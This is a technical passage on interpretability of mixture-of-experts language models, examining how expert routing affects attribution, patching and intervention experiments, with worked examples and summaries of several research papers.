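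An equal split at the router could be such a flaw. Suppose, for example, that the routed experts add 4 to the logit difference and the shared expert adds 3. With a fixed gate, the routed experts get 57 per cent of the credit. With an equal split, their credit falls from 4 to 2 and their share to 40 per cent. If the original graphs used an equal split, a fixed gate would raise the routed share.

Fixing the gate also drops any credit for influencing later routers. Neurons in both shared and routed experts can lose this credit, so the routed share would fall only if routed experts influence later routers more than shared experts do.

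The unsigned influence measure could also be biased towards the shared expert. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe its neurons as largely polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. If many were active at once and their contributions partly cancelled, the shared expert's influence would exceed its net contribution. Comparing signed contributions with influence in the same graphs would test this without changing how the router is treated.

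### From contributions to effects

An exact contribution compares an expert's output with zero, but an MoE layer never replaces an expert with zero in normal operation. If the router had not chosen expert 2 in the made-up layer, it would have chosen another expert. Suppose the replacement would have added 2.8 to the logit difference. Expert 2's contribution would still be 3, but choosing it over the replacement would have raised the logit difference by only 0.2. Other components may also make up for a missing contribution. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, switching off the top-scoring 1 per cent of feed-forward neurons made OLMoE rank the right answer among its ten most likely tokens about 35 per cent less often, compared with about 96 per cent less often for OLMo.

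The final normalisation can make the effect of removing an expert much smaller than its contribution. Suppose the made-up layer is the last in the model, the finished residual stream is (4, 4), and the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors is also (4, 4). The root mean square of the stream is 4, which gives the reading (1, 1) from the example and a logit difference of 8. Subtracting expert 2's output of (3, 0) leaves a stream of (1, 4), whose root mean square is about 2.92. The logit difference becomes 20/2.92, or about 6.9. Expert 2 contributed 3, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 1.1, because the rest of the stream is now divided by a smaller number.

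Direct logit attribution also misses contributions that pass through later layers. Suppose an expert in layer 5 writes a vector with no direct effect on the logit difference, and an expert in layer 10 reads that vector and adds 4 to the difference. Direct attribution gives the first expert 0 and the second 4. A total-effect score, which follows influence through later layers, could give each expert 4, for a sum of 8. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes this trade-off for neurons in dense models, where direct scores undervalue neurons that depend on later processing and total scores can credit two neurons for the same effect. The paper finds no clearly unbiased choice.

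*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses total effects to choose neurons and direct effects to weight the edges between them. The researchers compared the two kinds of edge weight on subject-verb agreement in the dense model Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the strongest edges and setting everything else to its average value. With direct effects, a tenth of the candidate edges preserved over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb. Total effects did worse. A ranking of experts by direct logit attribution has no edges to show indirect influence, so an expert in an early layer can rank last even if every later step depends on it.

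## Patching and replacing single experts

To measure an expert's effect rather than its contribution, a researcher has to patch it. In a dense model, every neuron and layer in the clean run has a counterpart in the corrupted run, so the researcher can copy any value from one to the other. In an MoE model, the two runs may use different experts, so an expert the researcher wants to restore may have produced no output in the corrupted run.

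### An expert with no counterpart

Suppose a layer runs two experts per token. On the clean prompt it selects experts 1 and 2, whose gate weights are 0.6 and 0.4. After gating, they add 3 and 2 to the logit difference. On the corrupted prompt it selects experts 1 and 3, whose gate weights are 0.5 each, and they add 1 and −1 after gating. The layer's contribution falls from 5 to 0.

A researcher can restore one expert by subtracting its corrupted contribution and adding its clean one, counting the contribution of an expert that did not run as zero. They can also restore the clean expert set, here experts 1 and 2, by running those experts on the corrupted input. If experts 1 and 2 would add 2 and 1 at full weight, and the corrupted router scores give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, together they add 1.8.

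| What the researcher restores | Experts in the mixture | Sum of gate weights | Layer's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Whole layer output | 1, 2 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Expert 1's contribution | 1, 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Expert 2's contribution | 1, 2, 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Expert 3's contribution | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expert set, with weights recomputed | 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Expert set and gate weights | 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

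The whole-layer patch combines the effects of the clean input, the clean choice of experts and the clean gate weights. The three single-expert patches add up to the same 5, but each produces a mixture whose gate weights do not sum to 1, which the model would never produce. Restoring the expert set isolates the choice of experts, which here accounts for 1.8 of the 5, but it requires running expert 2 on an input that the router would not have sent to it. A researcher can restore the gate weights alone only if both runs select the same experts, which rules it out here because expert 3 has no clean weight.

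The researcher must also decide whether later layers choose their experts again or use the same experts as in the original run. Xu and colleagues ran their expert replacements both ways to measure how much of the effect passes through changes in later layers' expert choices.

### Restoring a fact in Qwen3

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used single-expert patches to find experts that help a model recall facts, in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. Their prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false alternative. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they measured the logit of "Virginia" minus the logit of "Milan". They corrupted runs by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embedding matrix.

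They kept facts whose true and false answers were single tokens, whose clean logit difference was at least 1, and whose logit difference fell by at least 0.5 under the noise. This gave 256 facts for each of two models. They used half to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test those choices.

Lu and colleagues first restored the whole output of one MoE layer at the prompt's last token and measured the rescue, which is the rise in the logit difference over the noised run. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, layer 44 of 48 gave the largest rescue, averaging 0.90 on the test facts, compared with 0.59 for the next best layer. The noise had lowered the logit difference by about 5.7, so restoring layer 44 recovered only 16 per cent of the loss.

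They then picked expert 69 in layer 44, which had the highest average rescue among the layer's experts that ran on at least half of the selection facts. It ran on 116 of the 128 test facts in the clean run. To patch it, they took the noised layer output and added the expert's clean contribution minus its noised one, without rerouting or renormalising within the layer. They do not describe holding later layers' expert sets fixed, so the three remaining layers presumably chose experts as usual.

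| Patch at layer 44 | Test facts | Average rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 128 | 0.90 |
| Expert 69 | 128 | 0.46 |
| Expert 69, with the patch from a different fact | 128 | −0.03 |
| Expert 69, where it ran in the clean run | 116 | 0.51 |
| Active expert with the closest gate weight | 116 | 0.05 |
| Expert 69, scaled to the shorter patch | 116 | 0.24 |
| Closest-weight expert, scaled to the shorter patch | 116 | 0.05 |

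Expert 69 supplied about half of the layer's rescue. Another expert with a similar gate weight did almost nothing, so gate weight does not explain the effect. Scaling both experts' patches to the length of the shorter one cut expert 69's rescue by half, so patch length explains part of it. The patch from a different fact did not help, so expert 69 was supplying information specific to each fact rather than a general boost to correct answers.

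The choice of expert was also stable. Lu and colleagues repeated the selection with five random splits and five thresholds for how often an expert had to run, and they chose expert 69 all 25 times. But other experts were also useful. Expert 69 had the largest rescue of any active expert on 53 of 115 facts, and it never made the true answer the model's top prediction.

The rescue also varied widely between kinds of fact. It was above 0.8 for questions about citizenship, country, headquarters and place of work, but close to zero for genre. Each group contains only five to twelve facts, but the pattern suggests that expert 69 helps mainly with places.

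### Restoring a fact in Mixtral

The same procedure found no such expert in Mixtral, which runs two of eight experts per layer. On the test facts, layer 19 had a rescue of 0.46 and the selected expert had 0.10. The other active expert's rescue was on average 0.18 higher than the selected expert's.

At layer 19 of Mixtral, the noise changed the expert set on 70 of the 128 test facts, so on those facts at least one expert had no counterpart in the other run. The noise replaced one of the two experts on 61 facts and both on nine.

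Restoring both clean experts together gave a rescue of 0.46, matching the whole layer. Lu and colleagues found that random pairs of experts rescued 0.30 less. Random pairs are a weak baseline, because an expert that ran in neither run has a patch of zero, and most random pairs contain at least one. A better test used only pairs of experts that had run in at least one of the two runs. On the 70 facts where the two runs used different sets of experts, the clean pair's rescue was 0.18 higher than the average alternative's. This supports treating the pair as a unit, but it doesn't show that the two experts interact, since their patches add.

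Small differences between these figures mean little. Restoring every expert that ran in either run should reproduce the whole-layer patch exactly, but it gave a rescue of 0.49, compared with 0.46 for the whole-layer patch. In Qwen3, at least 14 facts showed a rescue of exactly zero even though expert 69 was active in the clean run. Low-precision arithmetic would explain both results.

### Three ways to remove an expert

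Researchers often test an expert by removing it, and the result depends on what takes its place. In the earlier made-up layer, whose three experts add 2, 3 and 0 to the logit difference, setting expert 2's output to zero lowers the total from 5 to 2 (leaving out the final normalisation). Sharing its gate weight of 0.3 among the others multiplies their contributions by 1/0.7, giving a total of 2.86. Running the replacement from that example instead gives 4.8.

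Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, used the first method, zeroing one active expert at one token in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They tested whether routing statistics, such as how often an expert runs or how large its outputs are, predict how much damage removing it does. For each of four statistics, they removed the highest-ranked active expert at a token and, separately, the lowest-ranked one. They did this at 200 tokens in each of five layers per model.

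No statistic reliably identified the more important expert in any model or layer, across 60 combinations of the three. The gate weight on the token itself did so only in OLMoE's last layer, where the effect was a modest 0.23 standard deviations. Selection frequency is therefore a poor guide to an expert's effect on a single token, as well as to its contribution.

A single-expert patch that has no effect in an early layer may mean only that other experts, or later layers, can compensate. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts from any one of the layers they tested between 0 and 9 of OLMoE, the average loss rose by less than 0.083, which corresponds to a fall of about 8 per cent in the typical probability of the correct token. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

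An expert's apparent value also depends on which other experts stay in place. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) held the expert set fixed in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE and added the chosen experts one at a time, in order of router score. Adding the next expert improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In the last layer of OLMoE, the most valuable addition lowered the loss by 0.091 and the final one by 0.003. A different order could give different values, because each expert is credited only with the improvement beyond what the earlier ones achieved.

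They also found that replacing the top-scored expert did more damage than replacing all the others together in seven of nine combinations of model and layer. In OLMoE's last layer, replacing the seven lower-ranked experts did more damage, by 0.085. The top-scored expert is therefore usually the best place to start, but patching it alone can miss most of a layer's effect.

### Expert identity and gate weight

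Forcing an idle expert to run changes both the expert set and the gate weights. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tried to separate these effects in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They recorded which expert ranked first in each layer on Chinese words about religion, then added a constant to that expert's router score in layers 16 to 31 while the model continued neutral English prompts. The router still chose the other seven experts.

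A strong push gave the forced experts gate weights of about 0.96 and made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as when random experts were forced. To test more natural weights, Athmaram and colleagues set the target expert's weight before renormalisation. At a weight of 0.42 (0.55 after renormalisation), religious words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unaltered model. The effect vanished at 0.125 (0.27 after renormalisation). Random experts left the probability at or below its normal level across the weights tested.

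The choice of expert therefore determined the direction of the effect, and the expert's weight determined its size. Even the weight of 0.27, which had no effect, is above the average of 0.23 that Zhuo and colleagues found for the top expert in layer 30 of this model. The experiment shows what these experts can do when they dominate a layer, but it is weak evidence of what they do under normal routing.

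### Testing whether the router chose well

Idle experts might also have given a better answer than the chosen ones. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the router's expert set with alternatives of the same size, one token at a time, on a model's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At one layer, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 top-ranked experts and kept the highest-scoring ones, repeating this to get 32 alternative sets. For each set, they recomputed the gate weights, ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the actual next token.

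They then grouped tokens by the average probability under the alternatives: above 90 per cent (confident), 50 to 90 per cent (ambiguous), and 50 per cent or below (fragile). These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where no later router can respond:

| Tokens | Share of tokens | Router's set is best of 33 | Router's set is in the top ten | Probability with router's set | Probability with best set |
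|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 80.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 26.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On fragile tokens, the best alternative raised the probability of the correct continuation by 20.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.8 points in gpt-oss-20b, 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 20.8 in OLMoE. It was smaller in earlier layers of Qwen3, at 11.4 points in layer 0 and 12.8 in layer 24.

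Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on such tokens. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because they identified the best set after seeing the next token. The best of 33 attempts will beat a typical attempt whenever the attempts differ, even if nothing could have predicted which would be best. By chance, the router's set would be best 3 per cent of the time and in the top ten 30 per cent of the time. On fragile tokens it was best less often than that but in the top ten more often. We would expect this because the alternatives are noisy versions of the router's own scores and should scatter around its choice.

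A better test is whether a router can learn to choose better. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 per cent of the parameters, to prefer the better expert sets on hard tokens. Both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then solved slightly more competition problems for most numbers of attempts allowed. On the original solutions, the new router's set was best for 1.9 per cent of fragile tokens, up from 0.6 per cent, but the average probability of fragile tokens under its sets fell from 37.5 to 35.0 per cent. Routing can therefore be improved, though probably by much less than the 20-point gap suggests.

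The gap shows that the choice of experts can matter a great deal on the tokens where a model is least certain, and attribution with a fixed gate leaves that choice out. How much credit the choice gets would depend on the comparison, since the router's set can look good against an average alternative and poor against the best one. These swaps also change several experts at once, so they measure the value of a set and not of any one expert.

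### From removal scores to new routing

Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, used removal experiments to change which experts a model runs. They removed an active expert on tokens that were hard for the model to predict, shared its gate weight among the others, and recorded how much the loss rose. Each expert's score was the average rise over all the hard tokens on which it ran. When the model answered questions, they rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 within each layer, added a tenth of each expert's score to its router probability, and selected the experts with the highest totals. They also let some layers run more experts and others fewer, keeping the total number of active experts about the same.

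Average accuracy on factual benchmarks rose from 48.0 to 50.0 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 38.1 to 43.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 33.6 to 35.5 in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3, changing only the choice of experts gave about two thirds of the gain. Most of DeepSeek's gain came from two of the three TruthfulQA measures. Its score on the trivia benchmark fell slightly, and its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 20.0 to 17.5 per cent.

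Hu and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence of dormant experts, which hold knowledge the router fails to use. The removal scores do not test this directly, because they come only from tokens on which the expert ran. An expert that helps on those tokens may be useless on tokens where the router does not select it.

The added term may also change routing more than Hu and colleagues intend. It can be as large as 0.1, whereas Chen and Yao found that the top expert in Qwen3.6 receives only 0.046 of the router's probability on average. If the routers here are similarly flat, the highest-scoring experts would run on nearly every token. The benchmark gains would then show that a fixed preference for certain experts helps with factual questions, not that the method recovers a neglected expert on a particular token.

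### A circuit test that failed on OLMoE

Expert switches can also complicate experiments on other parts of an MoE model. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (separate from the work of Xu and colleagues), Xu (2026) tested a method that takes little compute to find groups of attention heads that work together. It clusters heads that focus strongly on the same inputs. Xu then set the outputs of a cluster's heads to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size. Zeroing a real circuit should cause more damage than zeroing the random groups.

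The test succeeded in all four trials on two dense models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, though one success was weak. In the clearest case, removing ten heads from OLMo cut its accuracy on natural text from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent.

In OLMoE, clustering heads on natural text found almost no structure that matched known head types. Xu suspected that different inputs activate different experts, which changes how heads behave together. Grouping the 2,000 examples by their routing supported this. In one of the four groups, the agreement between clusters and known head types rose from 0.006 to 0.191, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Ten random groupings gave an average best score of 0.085, and none reached 0.191.

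Removing the resulting cluster of 22 heads nevertheless lowered the loss by 0.65 on that group of examples and by 1.25 on the rest. Removing random groups of heads lowered it by 0.08 and 0.20, respectively. Xu counts this as a failure because the loss moved in the wrong direction. But on the group where the cluster was found, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52, which counts as damage under Xu's own criteria, and accuracy barely changed. The loss can fall along with the correct token's logit if the logits of other tokens fall further.

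Routing probably explains why the first clustering failed, since grouping by route recovered a signal. There is no good evidence that routing explains why the removal failed. The cluster was a poor candidate because its 22 heads were spread over eight layers and only two of the heads matched a known type. Removing random heads also lowered the loss on natural text in both dense models, so that effect isn't specific to MoE models.

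Another result in the same paper suggests that routing does not prevent such tests from working. Xu chose OLMoE heads that attend to the first token and removed them at five stages of training. Each time, this reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, by 4.9 to 9.1 standard deviations of the random results.

Zeroing 22 heads changes the input to many routers, so the experiment combines the effect of removing the heads with the effect of any expert switches that follow. Xu did not repeat the removal while replaying the original expert sets. If the loss still fell under replay, expert switches could not be the cause.

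## How fixed-routing predictions fare when later layers switch experts

An attribution graph built with fixed routing predicts the effects of interventions, but when a researcher intervenes on the real model, later routers can choose different experts. Running the same intervention twice, once with natural routing and once with the original expert sets replayed, shows how much of its effect depends on these switches. Attention raises a similar problem in dense models, where both the graph and the tests of it usually hold attention fixed.

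### Perturbation tests in dense models

An attribution graph implies that changing one feature will change particular later features and the output. Ameisen and colleagues test these predictions by suppressing or reversing groups of features in the original model. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the features for the last digit of 36 suppressed the last-digit path and left the others mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 and 9. By the same pattern, reversing the features for the last digit of 59 should have given an answer ending in 2, as if the model were adding 6 and 6, but it answered 91. The graph was therefore better at predicting which path would change than at predicting the exact answer.

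A cross-layer feature adds to the outputs of many layers, so the researchers choose a range of layers to edit. They start from the feed-forward outputs of the unaltered run, change the feature's contribution to each layer in the range, and hold those layers' outputs at the new values. The model then runs forward from the end of the range. Holding the outputs prevents the feature's effect from counting twice, once directly and once through a layer in between. In an MoE model, it would also block the effects of expert switches inside the range, leaving only those in later layers, so the choice of range would partly determine how much rerouting a test allowed.

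To measure agreement more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. For pairs of features, the graph's influence score and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. Influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. Both comparisons ignore signs, so they can't be used to check whether the graph gets the direction of an effect right.

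Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, rescaling cannot reduce the error below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at that layer comes from direction rather than size. The errors grew over later layers, fastest in size. They suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors are partly responsible.

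These experiments kept the original model's attention patterns fixed at their values from the unaltered run. This almost guarantees that direct edges pass, so the tests are informative mainly about indirect effects, such as whether suppressing a "Dallas" feature lowers the "Austin" logit by weakening the "Texas" features in between. If a feature works by redirecting attention, its effect is missing from both the prediction and the measurement.

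This omission can hide the main step of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph, the answer "B" came from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention. Replaying expert sets in both the graph and the test would hide the effects of routing in the same way.

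### No equivalent test on an MoE replacement model

No published study appears to have run comparable tests on a replacement model of an MoE language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who built neuron graphs for Gemma 4 and two Qwen models, call their MoE work preliminary and report no interventions on those graphs. Their intervention on a neuron circuit was in a dense model, Gemma 3 27B, where they multiplied the outputs of 41 neurons linked to expressions of distress by −4. The share of replies that a judge model rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66 to 31 per cent.

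The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues lets researchers intervene on transcoder features and lists a transcoder for gpt-oss-20b. Its package page includes no tests of graphs built with that transcoder.

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each routed expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B A4B its own small set of transcoder features and, on each token, used only the sets of the experts that the router selected. This transcoder explained 43 per cent of the variance in the routed experts' weighted outputs, compared with 35, 37 and 12 per cent for three control designs. An expert switch would be visible in a graph based on it, since one expert's features would disappear and another's would appear. But error nodes would carry more than half of the variance, and Bistras and Johnson have not tested causal faithfulness.

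A full test would run each perturbation in at least three ways. The first would freeze attention, gate weights and expert sets, as the graph assumes. The second would keep only the expert sets fixed, so attention and gate weights could respond. The third would use natural routing, so experts could also switch. Comparing the results would show how much accuracy the graph loses by freezing each quantity.

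### Replacing experts under natural and fixed routing

Xu and colleagues made the last of these comparisons, between replayed expert sets and natural routing. They replaced whole experts rather than features, and predicted the effects from derivatives of the actual model rather than from an attribution graph. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 26B A4B on 24 difficult exam questions, eight each from MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They chose the questions without looking at whether the models answered them correctly.

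In each model they chose three layers to edit. Counting from zero, these were layers 27, 31 and 35 of Qwen's 40 and layers 17, 21 and 25 of Gemma's 30. Each intervention replaced one active expert in each of two or three of these layers, only at the last prompt token. The replaced expert had the highest, fourth-highest or lowest router score of the eight active experts, and its replacement was one of the 16 highest-scoring inactive experts. The model then recomputed the gate weights for the new set. They tested 32 interventions per question, 16 on two layers and 16 on three.

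Xu and colleagues ran every combination twice, with assigned expert sets in the three designated layers both times. Under natural routing, the remaining layers selected their experts afresh. In the other run, those layers kept their original expert sets, while gate weights, attention and everything else could still change. When they edited a pair of designated layers, the third therefore could not switch experts even under natural routing.

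An edit at the last token cannot affect earlier tokens, so only the last token's experts can change. In each model, twelve layers follow the first designated layer and two of them are also designated, so at most ten layers can switch experts. An edit to a feature on an early token could also alter routing at every later token, so it would have many more chances to cause a switch.

At least one later layer changed its expert set in 91.5 per cent of combinations on Qwen and 83.5 per cent on Gemma. On average, 3.18 layers changed on Qwen and 2.27 on Gemma. Xu and colleagues compared the measured effects with the five-step second-order prediction. Under natural routing, this prediction lets the routers choose experts again at each step.

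| | Qwen3.6, natural | Qwen3.6, fixed sets | Gemma 4, natural | Gemma 4, fixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the measured effect (logits) | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
| Average prediction error (logits) | 0.0553 | 0.00025 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |
| Error relative to each question's average effect | 53% | 0.3% | 34% | 0.3% |
| Share of the five largest effects identified | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

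An effect of 0.108 logits changes the odds between the two answers by about 11 per cent, and one of 0.401 changes them by about 49 per cent. Replacing two or three experts is therefore a modest edit, at least on Qwen. Yet under natural routing, the prediction error was about half the size of a typical effect on Qwen and a third on Gemma.

Fixing the expert sets in later layers cut the prediction error by a factor of about 220 on Qwen and 88 on Gemma, and the error fell on every question in both models. The effects kept 91.2 per cent of their natural average size on Qwen and 92.8 per cent on Gemma, so the error did not fall merely because the effects vanished.

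Xu and colleagues also sampled the path more finely under natural routing, on eight of the 32 combinations for each question. Going from five to 20 steps left Qwen's average error at 0.057 logits and lowered Gemma's only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.113. If the error came from curvature between the sample points, the extra points should have reduced it substantially. The jumps at expert switches, which no sampled slope includes, explain both this result and the drop in error under fixed expert sets.

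The experiment covered only 24 questions, one token position and three edited layers per model, but the drop was large and consistent enough to be strong evidence that expert switches cause most of the error in these cases. Xu and colleagues measured only a logit difference, so their results give little information about how often a switch changes the model's answer.

### Why similar averages hide different effects

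Replaying the expert sets often changes the result of an intervention a lot, even though the two averages in the table are close. Xu and colleagues also measured the gap between the natural and fixed-set effects of each combination. The gap averaged 0.058 logits on Qwen and 0.123 on Gemma, compared with average natural effects of 0.108 and 0.401.

Four made-up interventions with averages close to Qwen's show how this can happen:

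| Intervention | Natural effect | Fixed-set effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| C | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Average size | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.055 |

Fixing the expert sets reduces the average size of the effects by only 9 per cent, but it doubles B's effect, nearly halves D's and reverses the sign of C's. B also replaces D as the intervention with the second-largest effect, so a researcher who used fixed-set effects to choose two interventions to study would pick A and B and miss D.

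The average gap must be at least the difference between the two average sizes. The measured gap is about six times this minimum on Qwen (0.1078 − 0.0983 = 0.0095) and about four times on Gemma (0.0289). Many individual effects must therefore have shrunk while others grew or changed sign.

Even if a fixed-set method predicted every fixed-set effect exactly, its average error on natural effects would equal the measured gap, which is 54 per cent of the average natural effect on Qwen and 31 per cent on Gemma. The five-step prediction did about as well, with errors of 0.0553 on Qwen and 0.1215 on Gemma. More accurate derivatives would therefore do little to improve a fixed-routing method's predictions of what happens when the model can reroute.

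The missing 8.8 per cent of the effect on Qwen, or 7.2 per cent on Gemma, is also not necessarily the share carried by routing. The percentages compare average sizes, and rerouting can strengthen, weaken or reverse an effect. If switches turned every effect of 0.1 into −0.1, the average size would stay the same, so the ratio would be 100 per cent even though every effect had changed by 0.2. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that the fall in prediction error does not mean that nearly all of the original effect passes through switches.

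Subtracting the fixed-set effect from the natural one shows what changes when later layers can choose new experts, including everything that follows from those choices. Even for a single intervention, this difference does not cleanly isolate the router's part. The fixed-set run already includes some of the router's influence, because gate weights still respond, and it makes the original experts process altered inputs that the router would have sent elsewhere.

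### Choosing what to hold fixed

The main argument for fixed expert sets is that they let researchers study precisely how the experts that ran produced an answer. Switches to other experts are irrelevant to this narrower question, and Xu and colleagues found that smooth approximations can answer it almost exactly for edits of this size. Replaying the expert sets also makes errors easier to diagnose, because an expert switch cannot be the cause if a prediction fails.

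According to *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, a test of an attribution should hold fixed whatever the attribution held fixed and measure the same output score. Otherwise, the test may reject the attribution for failing to predict something it was never meant to predict. By this rule, interventions that test a graph computed with fixed expert sets should also keep those sets fixed.

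Natural routing is the better standard for judging fixed-routing predictions, because researchers usually trace circuits to learn about the model as it runs. The deployed model can reroute after an edit, and in these experiments some later layer did so after most edits. Someone who wants to know what will happen if they suppress a feature or remove an expert therefore needs the effect measured with natural routing. A run with the expert choices held fixed is the right way to check the calculation, but it can't show what the calculation left out. Comparing the two runs is also useful, because a large gap between their results identifies the interventions for which routing matters.

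Measuring both effects for a short list of edits takes two ordinary runs per edit. Choosing the list is harder, because a fixed-routing method can rank an important node too low to be included. Even the five-step prediction, which recomputes routing along the path, missed more than a third of the five largest effects on Qwen under natural routing.

The near-perfect fixed-set predictions are also a best case for attribution graphs, because Xu and colleagues used second derivatives of the real model and let attention, normalisation and gate weights respond. An attribution graph with a fixed gate freezes all three and uses a single linear approximation, so its predictions could be poor even when no expert switches. In dense models, the local replacement model's predictions similarly deteriorate over several layers.

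Longer paths can also reduce accuracy. With replayed expert sets, integrated gradients in OLMoE left 17 per cent of the output change unexplained after 200 steps, while Xu and colleagues' error was 0.3 per cent of the average effect with only five. The OLMoE path ran from a zero vector to the real embeddings, through inputs that no text would produce, whereas replacing a few experts is a much smaller change. Nguyen suggests that softmax routers may be part of the reason, because pilot runs on two other models that use them, Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE, did not settle at a low error either. But Qwen3.6 also has a softmax router, so the length and direction of the path are a more likely explanation.

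Xu and colleagues ran the main experiments in 32-bit arithmetic. In earlier measurements in the 16-bit format bfloat16, on their 56 MMLU-Pro questions, the five-step error under natural routing was 0.128 on Qwen and 0.163 on Gemma, compared with 0.063 and 0.114 in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding adds noise to the measured effects and can decide which of two nearly tied experts runs. Xu and colleagues did not report a fixed-set comparison in 16-bit arithmetic, so the tiny fixed-set errors may not carry over to models running at lower precision.

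### Selection in the model and in the tool

Some interpretability tools also use a top-k cutoff. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied sparse autoencoders that keep only the strongest features on each token (16 of 32,768 in the main example, from the small dense model Pythia-70M). Across five pairs of autoencoders, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's autoencoder kept in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, while reducing a feature by a tenth did so in only 19 to 25 per cent. Expert switches may likewise be less common after small edits than after the replacements that Xu and colleagues made.

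A standard attribution graph keeps the originally selected features, just as a graph with fixed expert sets keeps the original experts. In Li's main example, the standard graph's predictions of how the next layer's features would change had a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. Li's alternative adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, including the unselected ones, and then selects again, which reduced the median error to 0.121.

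However, selecting again predicted the model's output less accurately than keeping the original selection. Li put the predicted feature activations back into the model and measured the change in its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. Features that entered or left the selection produced a larger change in the model's activations than the model itself made.

This result does not justify ignoring expert switches. The autoencoder's cutoff exists only in the tool, so a feature can drop out of the selection without any jump in the model, whereas a router's cutoff is part of the model and crossing it changes which experts run. Graphs of MoE models can contain both kinds of cutoff, since the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on a Qwen layer keep only 32 features per token. If a feature disappeared from such a graph after an edit, a researcher would have to check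 the router's choices to tell whether the model had switched experts or only the transcoder had switched features.

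## Estimating the effect of expert switches

Gradients leave out the effect of expert switches, and measuring it directly takes a separate run for every edit. Xu and colleagues built a predictor that adds an estimate of this effect to the gradients. The predictor treats the smooth parts of the model as linear, applies the real top-k rule at every router, and uses no measurements from edited runs.

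### A precedent in attention

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) had already combined one exact step with a linear approximation for attention in dense models. The softmax in an attention head is almost flat when one score is far above the rest. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 6 and 0, so the first gets a weight of 0.998. A patch that lowers the first score by 8 cuts its weight to 0.119. The gradient at the original scores predicts a fall of only 0.02, so attribution patching would make the patch look unimportant.

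Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax with the patched query or key (the vectors from which a head computes its scores). They multiply the actual change in each attention weight $\alpha_k$ by the gradient with respect to that weight:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_k (\alpha_k^{\text{patched}} - \alpha_k)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_k}.$$

The correction still uses a linear approximation for everything after the softmax. Applying it to all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In the dense model Pythia 12B, it fixed many cases in which an important query or key had received a very low score.

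A router needs more than this, because the model never computes the outputs of idle experts. One expert switch can also cause others, so the exact step must be repeated at each later router.

### What the predictor records

Xu and colleagues first run the unedited model on the prompt. At each MoE layer from the first edited layer onwards, they record the router scores at the last token and the output of every expert, including those the router did not select. In Qwen3.6, the first edited layer is layer 27, so they record 3,328 expert outputs across 13 layers. The model itself computes 104 of these.

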